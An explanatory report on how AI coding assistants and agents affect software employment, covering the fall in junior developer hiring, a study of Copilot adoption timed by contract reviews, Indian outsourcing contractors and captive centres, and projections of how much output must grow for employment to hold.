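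## Why are firms hiring fewer junior developers?

Firms are hiring fewer junior developers for two main reasons. They cut technical hiring in general before AI tools were very useful, and those tools can now do much of the coding that firms used to give to beginners. The best available estimate is that one tool, GitHub Copilot, accounts for between a tenth and a half of the fall in technical hiring at large firms from 2022 to 2024. There is less evidence about coding agents.

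### Young developers in payroll records

In the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use, the youngest developers have fared much worse than older ones. In its monthly update in October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen a lot since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Employment had fallen modestly in the next-youngest groups and grown in all the older ones. The pattern is similar among customer service staff, whose work is also highly exposed to AI. Among home health aides, who do work that AI can hardly do, employment has grown most for the youngest.

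*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the employment shortfall of 22- to 25-year-olds across all AI-exposed occupations, relative to peers in less-exposed ones, grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Experienced workers show no such gap. In the most exposed two-fifths of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%.

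This gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations fell only from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations. Young developers are therefore part of a wider pattern among office workers, so a cause that affects only software, such as the 2022 tax change, can't explain all of it.

The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Since 2022, people of all ages have become less likely to join or leave a firm. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in jobs highly exposed to AI as in jobs it hardly affects, whereas layoffs of juniors would have pushed departures up. Young programmers who already have a job are probably at less risk than those still looking for one.

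For a time after ChatGPT's release, base pay rose somewhat faster for young developers than for older ones. That could happen without employers wanting young developers more. If a firm stops hiring its lowest-paid beginners, the average pay of its remaining young developers goes up even if nobody gets a rise.

The most direct evidence for AI's role comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether users hand over a whole task or work on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where users hand over whole tasks. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure lost about 10% more of its workers aged 22 to 25. Among workers over 50, the difference was less than 1%.

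### Reasons to doubt that AI explains the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons to be cautious about their findings. One is that young workers in the most exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic. Their employment rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30 points, so almost half of the fall only reversed the earlier gain.

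The table covers firms with records back to 2018 and shows how much further employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Allowing for education also shrinks this gap.

| Differences between occupations that the estimate allows for | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
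| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not significant |

It isn't clear which estimate is best. If the pandemic harmed recent graduates' education, adjusting for education correctly removes the effect of a separate cause. But if AI is best at knowledge that people learn from textbooks, the adjustment also removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

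Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national survey, at about 2 points compared with 13 in the payroll data. Most of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21 and 23 points.

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame rising interest rates rather than AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI tools, but much of their argument relies on dates that anyone can check. Job listings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. By June 2023, almost half of the decline that the original payroll study found among young developers and customer service workers had already happened. Few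 companies could have replaced their beginners with AI by then, because OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with the security assurances that large companies want, until late August.

A general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. In an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds would turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds would arrive. The other age groups would stay the same size.

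This explains the start of the gap well, but its growth since then less well. Someone whom a firm would have hired at 22 in 2022 would now be 26 and would no longer count in the youngest group. The gap could keep widening only if firms went on hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs than for other jobs, even after interest rates had stabilised and begun to fall. *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 2.8% in the year to April 2024 and by more than 4% a year after that.

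Brynjolfsson also replies that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, are among the least exposed to AI. This is less convincing than it sounds, because the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. It may not capture how much the 2022 rate rises hurt software companies.

Other researchers also disagree about the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarises several of their studies. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attributed the fall in junior hiring to remote work, which may make beginners harder to train. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues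 repeated their analysis with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a decline.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. With their broadest set of controls, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a statistically significant decline only from 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the earlier losses probably had other causes. Crane and Soto found that coders as a whole began to fall behind at about the same time.

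### The Copilot experiment

Raymond and Dillon compared firms rather than occupations, because comparing occupations can't fully separate the effect of AI from other differences between them. They studied 5,414 multinationals that already used GitHub to manage their code and employed 38% of US programming workers. Firms that bought Copilot had already been hiring faster than those that didn't, so comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading. Raymond and Dillon needed something that led some firms to adopt Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

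They used the dates of contract reviews. Before a large firm buys new software, its lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve it. These people already meet when the firm's GitHub contract comes up for review, so that is the easiest time to add Copilot. The firms had fixed their review dates before Copilot went on sale to companies in January 2023. One firm might reach its review in February and another in October, depending on when each had first signed up.

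The reviews increased adoption. Before their review, about 4% of firms without Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than one still waiting for review, and its monthly hiring of technical workers was 7.6% lower.

Most firms did not adopt Copilot because of the review, since some already had it and others still didn't want it. If reviews affected hiring only through Copilot, the whole difference must come from the fifth or so of firms that adopted it because of the review. The effect on those firms is

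θ = ρ / π

Here *ρ* is the effect of a review on the logarithm of hiring, and *π* is its effect on the share of firms with Copilot. The monthly figures give −0.079 / 0.193 ≈ −0.41, which is a 34% fall in hiring. The same calculation with quarterly figures gives a 29% fall, which Raymond and Dillon emphasise. This means hiring in a typical quarter was 29% lower than it would have been, not that it fell by another 29% every quarter.

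The 29% estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, which includes zero. The 7.6% drop after a review is statistically significant, so we can be more confident that hiring slowed after the reviews than about how much Copilot reduced it at each firm.

Budget cuts alone probably don't explain why technical hiring fell after contract reviews. Hiring of accountants did not fall after a review, and reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring. The decline also began about five months after the review, which fits a gradual introduction of the tool better than a sudden budget cut. Departures did not rise detectably, although the estimate is consistent with an increase of up to 12%.

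#### Which jobs firms stopped filling

Raymond and Dillon then looked at which technical jobs were affected. They had a language model read job descriptions from before Copilot and estimate how much of each job was writing, testing, explaining and debugging code. The share was 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers and 33% for data engineers, but only 15% for cybersecurity engineers and 7% for systems engineers.

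Jobs with more coding did not suffer a larger drop in hiring overall, and neither did junior jobs. Hiring fell in jobs that were both junior and heavy on coding. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, hiring of junior software engineers, a group that includes interns and trainees, fell by about 40%. Hiring of experienced software engineers did not change detectably, nor did hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers. The estimates imply a large change in where beginners start:

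| | Before Copilot | With Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Junior technical hires who go into coding-heavy roles | 72% | 52% |
| Juniors among all hires in coding-heavy roles | 57% | 45% |
| Juniors among all hires in other technical roles | 54% | 68% |

Iscenko and Curto Millet report a result that seems to contradict the payroll study. They found that listings for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, and that junior listings stabilised sooner. But they combined many occupations, from accountants to receptionists, so their figures may hide a fall in junior coding jobs if firms are hiring more juniors for other work.

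Firms also raised their requirements for experienced software engineers. In the second half of the year after a review, newly hired experienced engineers had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Hires from outside the firm fell by about 13%, while internal moves into these jobs did not change significantly. This could hurt developers with only a few years' experience, who may be looking for their second job as these requirements rise.

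### How much of the slump Copilot explains

Technical hiring at the firms in the study fell from 55.3 people per firm per quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024, a drop of 16.1. Raymond and Dillon made three estimates of how much Copilot contributed to the drop, each with a different assumption about which firms it affected.

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm per quarter | Share of the slump |
|---|---|---|
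| Every firm's hiring fell by the average effect of a contract review | 1.7 | 10% |
| Copilot reduced hiring only at the share of adopters that needed a review to prompt them | 3.0 | 19% |
| Copilot reduced hiring by the same percentage at every firm that adopted it | 8.1 | 51% |

The 10% figure is the average effect of a contract review, not the effect of using Copilot. Reviews did not lead most firms to adopt Copilot, so the effect of using it is much larger.

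The 19% figure applies the full effect of Copilot but sets it to zero at firms that would have bought it anyway. That seems too cautious, because those firms were presumably the most eager to use it.

The 51% figure assumes that the keen firms cut hiring as much as the others. About half the firms had Copilot by 2024, and its estimated effect of 29% happens to equal the whole slump, so on that assumption Copilot accounts for about half the slump. The keen firms may have cut hiring by less, because they started with earlier, weaker versions of Copilot and may have used it to take on more projects. But they could also have cut hiring by more, so 51% is not a strict upper limit.

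Copilot may well account for between 19% and 51% of the fall in technical hiring, but these figures depend on original estimates that are uncertain. They also cover all technical hires, and Copilot's share of the fall in junior coding jobs alone was probably larger. Even on the highest estimate, about half of the fall in technical hiring had other causes. At firms that never bought Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

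The data end in June 2025 and cover an assistant, not agents. Agents do more of a junior developer's work than an assistant does, so they could reduce junior hiring further or start to affect experienced engineers. The best early evidence is Borri and colleagues' finding that agents mainly affected listings for non-senior jobs, though it covers all occupations, not just software.

The firms in the Copilot study are also large and old, averaging about 8,300 employees. Some of the juniors they did not hire may have found jobs at smaller companies, which might hire more people if software becomes cheaper to make.

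### Why juniors lose out when AI helps them most

In experiments, beginners usually gain more from AI than experienced workers do. One might expect this to make them more attractive to employers, since a junior with Copilot can do more for the same salary. Raymond and Dillon explain why it may not, using a simple identity for the number of workers a firm needs in a group:

L = mT / a

Here *T* is the firm's total number of software tasks, *m* is the share that goes to the group, and *a* is how many tasks each member can finish. AI can increase *T*, which creates work for everyone. It also raises *a*, so the firm needs fewer people for the same amount of work. And it can change *m* if one group takes over tasks from another.

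Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a month. Juniors do 40% of them, at 10 tasks each, so the firm needs 40 juniors. Seniors do the rest, at 20 each, so it needs 30 seniors. The firm then adopts an AI tool that raises juniors' output by 40% and seniors' by 25%, and it takes on 10% more work. Seniors also start doing some of the small tasks they used to hand to juniors, so the juniors' share of tasks falls to 30%.

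| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total tasks | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Tasks that juniors do | 400 | 330 |
| Tasks per junior | 10 | 14 |
| Juniors needed | 40 | 24 |
| Tasks that seniors do | 600 | 770 |
| Tasks per senior | 20 | 25 |
| Seniors needed | 30 | 31 |

The juniors gained more from the tool, but the firm needs 16 fewer of them. It would have needed 31 juniors if they had kept their 40% share of the work, so about half of the fall comes from their higher output and about half from seniors taking over their tasks.

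Seniors can take over this work because juniors' coding is easier to separate from the rest of the job. On the shoe shop's website, a senior engineer might ask a junior to write a check for declined payments. The task also suits AI, because she can describe it in a few sentences and test the result without knowing how it was written.

The senior developer's coding is harder to hand over because she does it while working out how payments fit into the order system and what the accountants need. She is also responsible if the website charges someone twice. AI can write much of her code too, but the shop still needs her for the rest of her job. She may even have more work, because someone has to review the AI's code.

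A result from Raymond and Dillon supports this explanation. When they measured coding separately for each level of seniority, the difference between junior and senior hiring hardly changed. Junior software jobs involve somewhat more coding than senior ones, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason AI affects them more. However, Raymond and Dillon didn't directly measure how easy the coding was to separate, and Copilot may simply save more time on the kinds of code that juniors write.

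### How this compares with offshoring

The work that firms moved to India in the 2000s was much like the work that juniors are losing now. In both cases, the tasks most at risk were those that one person could describe and hand off without much further contact. Coding from a written specification was among the easiest work to offshore, and offshoring hurt programmers more than software engineers.

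AI tools can take over much smaller pieces of work than offshore teams can. An offshore team needs a contract, a specification and people to coordinate with it, so it makes little sense to send it a two-hour job. A developer can give that job to an AI tool in a minute. Small jobs like this used to be a good way to keep beginners busy while they learned the system. Offshoring mostly threatened programmers as an occupation, whereas AI tools have so far affected junior jobs within software engineering.

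In Tambe and Hitt's survey, older IT workers were the most likely to say that offshoring had displaced them. This time the youngest have lost the most, because firms have left junior positions unfilled while keeping their existing staff. That is closer to Matloff's 2006 warning that entry-level jobs would disappear.

When American firms sent simple coding to India, junior engineers there learned by doing it. After some years they could take on harder projects, and some later moved to the United States. When an AI tool does the same work, no beginner anywhere gets the practice.

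### Fewer computer science students

Students have noticed the weak job market. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports data that the National Student Clearinghouse collects from US colleges. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, undergraduate enrolment in the field fell by 18%, which implies a fall of about 7% in the first year, and graduate enrolment fell by 27%.

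Press coverage links the decline in enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. That is plausible, since enrolment also fell after the dot-com crash, but the figures don't show why students chose another subject. Graduate programmes in the United States enrol many foreign students, so visa rules could explain part of their larger fall.

The smaller classes can't explain why firms hire fewer juniors today, because most students who started in 2026 won't graduate until about 2030. When they do, they will have less competition for whatever entry-level jobs remain. If firms want more juniors by then, they may have trouble finding them.

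### Where future senior engineers will come from

Experienced software engineers at the firms in the Copilot study earned their first degree almost nine years ago on average, so the people who will fill those jobs in the mid-2030s should be starting their careers about now. If firms hire too few of them, they may later run short of the experienced staff they increasingly prefer.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and from mentors. Many developers begin to acquire it in junior jobs. But each firm has an incentive to let others do the training, because a junior it has trained for three years can leave for a competitor. Hiring only experienced engineers could be sensible for one firm, but if every firm did so, they would eventually run out of them.

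A shortage would develop slowly, however. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experienced engineers, of whom 35 leave each year. If 50 juniors start each year and 35 stay long enough to become experienced, the number remains steady. If firms hire 40% fewer juniors, only 30 start and 21 become experienced. Once these smaller groups reach that stage, perhaps five years later, the number of experienced engineers falls by 14 a year, or 14% over a decade. The real decline would probably be slower still, since the 40% applies only to some large firms that adopted Copilot.

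Firms would have time to respond. Raymond and Dillon expect that firms may hire more juniors again if experienced engineers become scarce, though new recruits would need years to catch up. Beginners may also reach senior jobs by other routes. The share of juniors among new hires rose in technical roles with less coding, such as systems and infrastructure, and people who start there could move into software engineering later. But it is unclear whether they would learn enough about designing software without writing much of it.

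Matloff gave a similar warning about offshoring, but enough beginners still entered the profession, which is mildly reassuring. However, offshoring left many small coding tasks in the home country, and AI tools do those tasks well.

There would also be no shortage of senior engineers if agents learned to do most of their work. A firm that expects this within ten years has little reason to train juniors now, but if the firm is wrong, it will have too few people who understand its software.

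A shortage of experienced developers would probably show up first in what firms pay to recruit them. Among older workers who change jobs, starting pay has risen slightly faster in AI-exposed occupations than in others. The drop in junior hiring can't explain this yet, because a graduate hired in 2023 would have only about three years' experience today.

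## Are agents replacing offshore programmers first?

Agents don't appear to be replacing offshore programmers before others, at least in India, where employment in the technology industry grew by 2.3% in the year to March 2026. The largest contractors there have almost stopped growing, while captive centres have hired many people. Agents are probably reducing the staff on some outsourcing contracts, even as clients renew them.

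### Two opposed predictions

Firms offshored the work that was easiest to specify, which is also the easiest to hand to an agent. If the shoe shop has already written a detailed specification of its wallet payments for an Indian contractor, it can give the same document to an agent. Raymond and Dillon add that a firm may find it easier to cut hiring far from headquarters, where it faces less social pressure and reputational risk.

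AI could also have the opposite effect, because it can help people communicate across a language barrier and explain an unfamiliar program to an engineer in Bengaluru who can't walk over and ask the person who wrote it. In the earlier example, the shop kept the refund rules at home because working them out took six times as long from India. If AI cut that to three times as long, the task would cost $45 offshore for every $60 at home, and the shop would have a reason to move it.

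Which prediction is right may depend on the tool. A coding assistant makes an offshore engineer more useful, but an agent that can do the whole task could replace her.

### Hiring in India after Copilot

Raymond and Dillon tested the two predictions on the 4,509 firms in their Copilot study that already had staff in India. A year after the contract review that made a firm more likely to adopt Copilot, its technical hiring was about 6% lower in India and about 3% lower in its home country.

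The estimate for India has a standard error of 0.189, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall in hiring to a 36% rise, so Copilot could have greatly reduced or greatly increased hiring there. The gap between the two countries' estimates is about a sixth of that standard error. Detecting a true gap of three points would take roughly 140 times as much data, because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Raymond and Dillon say the estimates are too imprecise to show a difference, and conclude only that they found no evidence of a shift towards India.

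Even a precise estimate would have left out much of the offshore industry. The study counts only the firms' direct employees, who in India mostly work in captive centres. If a bank adopted Copilot and cancelled a contract with an Indian supplier, the lost jobs would not appear in the bank's figures. The estimate is also for a coding assistant, not agents.

### The large contractors

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, the two largest contractors based in India, had about 906,000 employees between them in March 2022 and 913,000 in March 2026. In between, they hired heavily and then lost about 39,000 people in the year to March 2024. Coding agents were still rare that year, so they didn't cause the fall.

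Cognizant has its headquarters in New Jersey but 73% of its staff in India, according to its annual report to US regulators (Cognizant, 2026).

| Company | A year earlier | Latest year-end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS (March 2026) | 607,979 | 584,519 | −3.9% |
| Infosys (March 2026) | 323,578 | 328,594 | +1.6% |
| Cognizant (December 2025) | 336,800 | 351,600 | +4.4% |

The earlier figures come from Zee Business' *TCS Q4FY26 Results*, another Zee Business article on Infosys, and Morningstar's *Cognizant Technology Solutions Corp*. Wipro had 242,156 employees in March 2026, according to Construction World's *Wipro Reports Annual And Quarterly Results*. The combined headcount of TCS, Infosys, Wipro, HCLTech and Tech Mahindra fell by just over 7,000 that year, according to IANS's *Top IT firms’ hiring turns negative as headcount falls over 7,000*. TCS alone lost 23,460 employees, so the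 other four companies' combined headcount grew by about 16,000.

Most of the TCS losses came in a single quarter, between June and September 2025, when its headcount fell by 19,755. Some newspapers reported this as 20,000 layoffs. TCS said it had dismissed about 6,000 people by then, mainly in middle and senior jobs, according to Storyboard18's *TCS to ‘release with care’ mid-level staff* (2025). The other departures were a mix of voluntary and involuntary, though a union accused TCS of playing down the layoffs (PTI's *TCS Headcount Drops* has both accounts).

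The apparent recovery in hiring in 2026 came entirely from TCS. Das (2026), in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*, reported that the same five companies added 16,055 people between April and September, compared with 3,097 a year before. TCS shrank by 14,665 in the earlier period and grew by 13,537 in the later one, while the number of people added by the other four companies fell from about 17,800 to 2,500.

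Headcount can also leave out people doing the work, such as subcontractors. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* that TCS used more subcontractors in the third quarter of 2026.

Graduate hiring has dropped much further than headcount. TCS took on about 100,000 graduates in the boom year to March 2022, but made only 25,000 offers for the year to March 2027. About 24,000 of those graduates had joined by September. Infosys planned to hire 20,000. This resembles the fall in junior hiring at American firms, but TCS cut experienced staff while it continued to recruit beginners. Indian graduates are cheap, and a contractor that bills clients for a team's work can lower its costs by putting more juniors on the team.

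### Weak demand or AI?

Judging by its revenue, TCS got about as much work from foreign clients as a group in the year to March 2026 as it had the year before. TCS (2026) reports total revenue of $30.0 billion, down 2.4% after adjusting for exchange rates. Revenue from clients in India, who had supplied 8.6% of the total, fell by 28.6%, which accounts for the whole decline. Revenue from the rest of the world was flat, and North American revenue rose by 0.2%.

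Infosys grew by 3.1% on the same basis, according to its *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%*, and expected growth of 1.5% to 3.5% the following year. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) shows that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose from the previous quarter by 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, and did not change at Wipro. Cognizant forecast faster growth, of 4% to 6.5%, for 2026.

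These growth rates are low for an industry that once expected to grow by 20% to 30% a year, but AI is only one possible reason. The Indian rating agency ICRA attributes its forecast of 3% to 4% growth in the year to March 2027 to weak demand and uncertainty about AI. Business Standard's *India's IT companies likely to see sombre H1 FY27 as weakness persists* (2026) also cites geopolitical tension. Nobody has separated these causes the way Crane and Soto tried to for American coders.

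### Jobs moved to captive centres

When a client moves work from a contractor to its own office in Bengaluru, the contractor loses jobs but India may lose none, so contractors' figures alone exaggerate any loss to India. In its annual report, Cognizant lists these client-owned offices, known as captive centres, among its competitors and warns that they may be cheaper. It also earns money by helping clients set them up. TCS does similar work, including for an American pharmacy chain whose five-year contract includes captive centres.

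Nasscom, the industry association, publishes employment totals that include both contractors and captive centres. Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* puts them at 5.67 million people in the year to March 2024, 5.8 million a year later and an estimated 5.95 million in the year to March 2026. The industry added about 135,000 jobs in the latest year. These totals also cover call centres, hardware and other non-software work.

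Captive centres have grown faster than the industry as a whole. They employed 2.36 million people in March 2026, according to Nasscom-Zinnov, up from about 1.7 million five years earlier, according to IBTimes India's *Nasscom Warns H-1B Fee Hike Could Impact US Innovation, Jobs*. They added an average of 132,000 jobs a year over that period. If they grew at the same pace in the latest year, they accounted for almost all of the industry's job growth, while contractors and other employers together added almost no jobs.

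The totals don't track individual workers, so they can't show how many programmers moved from a contractor to a captive centre. A captive centre may also expand because its owner is moving work out of the United States. The totals do rule out a large net loss of Indian technology jobs up to March 2026, though the industry might have grown faster without AI.

Revenue is growing faster than employment, as we would expect if AI were saving labour. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) puts revenue growth at 6.1%, so revenue per worker rose by about 3.7%. Higher prices or a shift to better-paid work would have the same effect. Business Standard reported that Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, agreed that revenue and headcount were diverging and said that companies were hiring fewer people from universities.

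### The claim that agents are the new offshore

LeadDev's *Is “agent-shoring” the end of software team offshoring?* (2026) reports that some companies now give agents the work they would once have sent abroad. Its main source is Lexi Reese, who runs Lanai, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI. She calls agents the new offshore and says her customers often bring up the idea. She has a commercial interest in companies using more agents, and the article gives no figures for how many have switched.

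The best example in the article is Patrick Husting, an entrepreneur who had hired offshore developers for 15 years. He turned away a developer he had worked with for a decade because he could now do the work himself with AI tools. The developer replied that he thought AI had replaced him. But Husting also used an agent to rewrite part of an app for horse riders, and he said it would have been hard to justify paying an offshore developer for that job. AI displaced a developer in the first case, but nobody lost work in the second, because the job would probably have waited for years without the agent.

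Lauren Thomas, an economist at Deel, which helps companies employ people in other countries, sees a more modest change. Technology companies were hiring fewer general software developers offshore through Deel, although the number of software jobs was still growing. The share of those jobs that went offshore was flat or falling. Companies sought more AI developers abroad, but these were a very small part of the total. Deel earns money from foreign hiring, so it has little reason to exaggerate the decline, but its clients are not typical of the banks and retailers that hire TCS.

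#### Renewals

Large companies don't appear to be replacing offshore contracts with agents, because the big contractors aren't signing fewer of them. TCS signed contracts worth $40.7 billion in the year to March 2026, including $12 billion in the last quarter, one of its highest quarterly totals. Marks & Spencer, the British retailer, renewed a partnership with TCS of more than ten years, and a British financial company extended one of more than 15 years by another five. Cognizant (2026) reported that its bookings rose by 5% in 2025 to $28.4 billion.

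Contractors announce the renewals they win and seldom the ones they lose, so the total value of signed contracts is stronger evidence than individual announcements. But the totals count promised work rather than current work. Many contracts last several years, and a longer contract raises the total without adding any work this year. Wipro warns investors in its annual filing that clients can end some contracts with as little as 15 days' notice and no penalty. TCS signed contracts worth more than a year's revenue, yet its revenue did not grow.

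#### Prices

A client can also renew a contract and cut the number of people working on it. Suppose an insurer pays a contractor $10 million a year for a team of 250. With agents, 175 people can do the same work. The insurer knows this, so it renews for five years at $8 million a year. The contractor announces a $40 million deal and cuts 75 jobs from the team.

Some evidence suggests that this is happening. IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026) summarises a report by the bank BNP Paribas on 15 Indian companies. The report found that clients were demanding a share of the productivity gains from AI, which put pressure on prices and shrank the contractors' older business. Some contracts let clients demand a share of these gains before renewal. Wipro's filing describes clauses that let a client commission a study comparing Wipro's prices and efficiency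 gains with those of competitors, after which Wipro may have to charge less for the rest of the contract.

Infosys gave a different account in April 2026. According to Quartr's *Infosys (INFY) Q4 25/26 (Media) earnings summary*, prices were stable and provided most of the year's growth, while work volume was weaker. This could mean Infosys was doing more expensive kinds of work, even if clients paid less for routine coding. TCS also raised its operating margin to 25%, its highest in four years, so clients haven't received all the savings.

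Contractors probably use agents to do some of the work that their junior staff would have done. That would explain why contracts survive while revenue and graduate hiring are weak. But this is a guess based on company totals, and weak demand could produce similar figures.

### If offshore work went first

Engineers in rich countries might benefit at first if agents took over only the offshore work. In the main offshoring example, moving 30% of the tasks abroad cut the price of software to 0.88 of its original level. If agents do those tasks for 5% of the home cost, the price falls another 19%, to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.715 of the original. Each unit of software still needs the same amount of work at home, so higher sales create jobs there. With a demand elasticity of 1, home employment would rise by 23%, or by 10% if labour makes up only half the price.

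However, agents could also take over tasks still done at home, because distance, which determined what stayed there in the 2000s, doesn't matter to an agent. In the less favourable case, the 10% gain would disappear once agents did about 40% of all tasks instead of 30%, or roughly one in seven of those still done at home. Firms that never offshored anything wouldn't have this gain to begin with. There is also little sign that agents are replacing offshore programmers first, since American contract software firms have been shrinking too.

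Captive centres in India are moving away from general technology jobs and hiring people who combine AI engineering with knowledge of a particular business, according to Business Today (2026). Companies that build their own AI systems give their Indian offices more complex work than companies that only use AI. If agents do the routine coding, engineers in Bengaluru may compete harder for the design and product work that used to stay in the United States.

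## What would have to happen for agents to shrink the profession?

The profession would shrink if agents cut the human work needed for each piece of software faster than demand for software grew. If agents cut that work by 60% in five years, software output would have to grow by about 20% a year to keep employment level, perhaps twice as fast as it grew before ChatGPT. The cut so far looks much smaller at most firms. It may be close to 60% at the leading AI companies, but at least one of them, Anthropic, is growing so fast that it is still hiring more engineers.

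### How fast output would have to grow

If each unit of software needs a share *s* less human labour after *T* years, employment stays level only if output grows each year by

g = (1 − s)^(−1/T) − 1

At the middle of the ACM's range, offshoring took 2.5% of jobs a year, and output had to grow by 2.6% a year to make up for the loss. A 60% cut over five years would require output to grow by 20% a year, nearly eight times that rate.

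| Fall in human labour per unit | Growth needed if it takes 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13% a year | 7% | 4% |
| 60% | 36% | 20% | 10% |
| 80% | 71% | 38% | 17% |
| 90% | 115% | 58% | 26% |

Software has no natural unit, so nobody knows exactly how fast output has grown. A rough estimate combines growth in the number of coders with growth in output per coder. Crane and Soto found that the number of US coders grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT. If output per coder rose by 5% a year, which is a guess, software output grew by about 10% a year.

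Five more years at that rate would multiply output by 1.6. If each unit then took 60% less labour, employment would fall by 36%. If the same cut took ten years, output would have longer to grow, and employment would rise by 4%.

At most firms, agents have probably made only a modest cut so far in the labour needed per unit of output. In the latest version of Chen and Stratton's study, firms that adopted agents completed 13.7% more tasks with about the same number of people, so each task took about 12% less labour. Demirer and colleagues found 30% more releases per developer, which means 23% less labour per release if hours did not change.

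### Deciding, executing and delivering

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) compare software work to a sandwich. The top layer is deciding what to build, the middle is designing and writing the software, and the bottom is delivering it, which includes testing, integration and maintenance.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI compresses only the execution stage of software work. Before it, somebody still has to weigh what users want, what the business needs and what the law allows, and after it, a team has to answer for what it releases. Both jobs require people who understand the system. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper which found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. They conclude that even instant, perfect execution would be only a small change from today.

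That range is too wide to support the conclusion. If agents eliminated all coding time and nothing else changed, labour per unit of output would fall by 9% at the low end and 61% at the high end. To keep employment steady over five years, output would have to grow by 2% a year at the low end and 21% a year at the high end. The high end of the sandwich model therefore leads to about the same 60% cut that would threaten employment.

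Narayanan and Kapoor also say that most of the compression has already happened. That may be true of teams that use agents heavily, but Robbes and colleagues estimate that fewer than a third of GitHub projects had adopted an agent by February 2026, so most of the compression is still ahead for the rest.

If agents take over some of the decisions too, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move on to harder ones. Once every firm can leave a decision to AI, making it well no longer gives any of them an advantage, so they compete on the decisions that AI can't yet make. This is a good reason to think that judgement will stay valuable, but it leaves open how many people firms will need for it. Their comparison of future engineers to crane operators has the same problem, because a crane needs an operator but also does lifting that once took many labourers.

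However good agents become, society can choose to keep people accountable for the software they deliver, through law and professional norms. Liability already makes firms careful. But a law that holds someone responsible for a payment system doesn't determine how many engineers maintain it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about demand is stronger. Farm employment collapsed because people can eat only so much. Software production, by contrast, has grown "a millionfold", and the number of US programmers has risen from almost none around 1950 to millions. They give no source for the millionfold figure, but that much growth over 76 years is about 20% a year, the rate needed in the main scenario.

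But much of that growth came from adding programmers. If there were 1,000 programmers in 1950 and 2 million today, output per programmer would have risen 500-fold, and the labour needed per unit of output would have fallen by about 8% a year. A 60% cut in five years is a fall of almost 17% a year. Demand has kept up with rapid productivity growth for decades, but agents could double the pace of that growth.

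A reader who works on a product search engine replied to the essay that demand also grows in ways that are hard to see. The search works as well as it ever did, but colleagues complain that it has "degraded", because they now expect a search engine to understand context. Building one that does takes far more work, though it is nominally the same feature. If standards keep rising like this, the work in each feature will shrink less than one would expect from agents' speed, and the improvement won't show up in a count of apps or releases.

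### The case that agents won't stop at writing code

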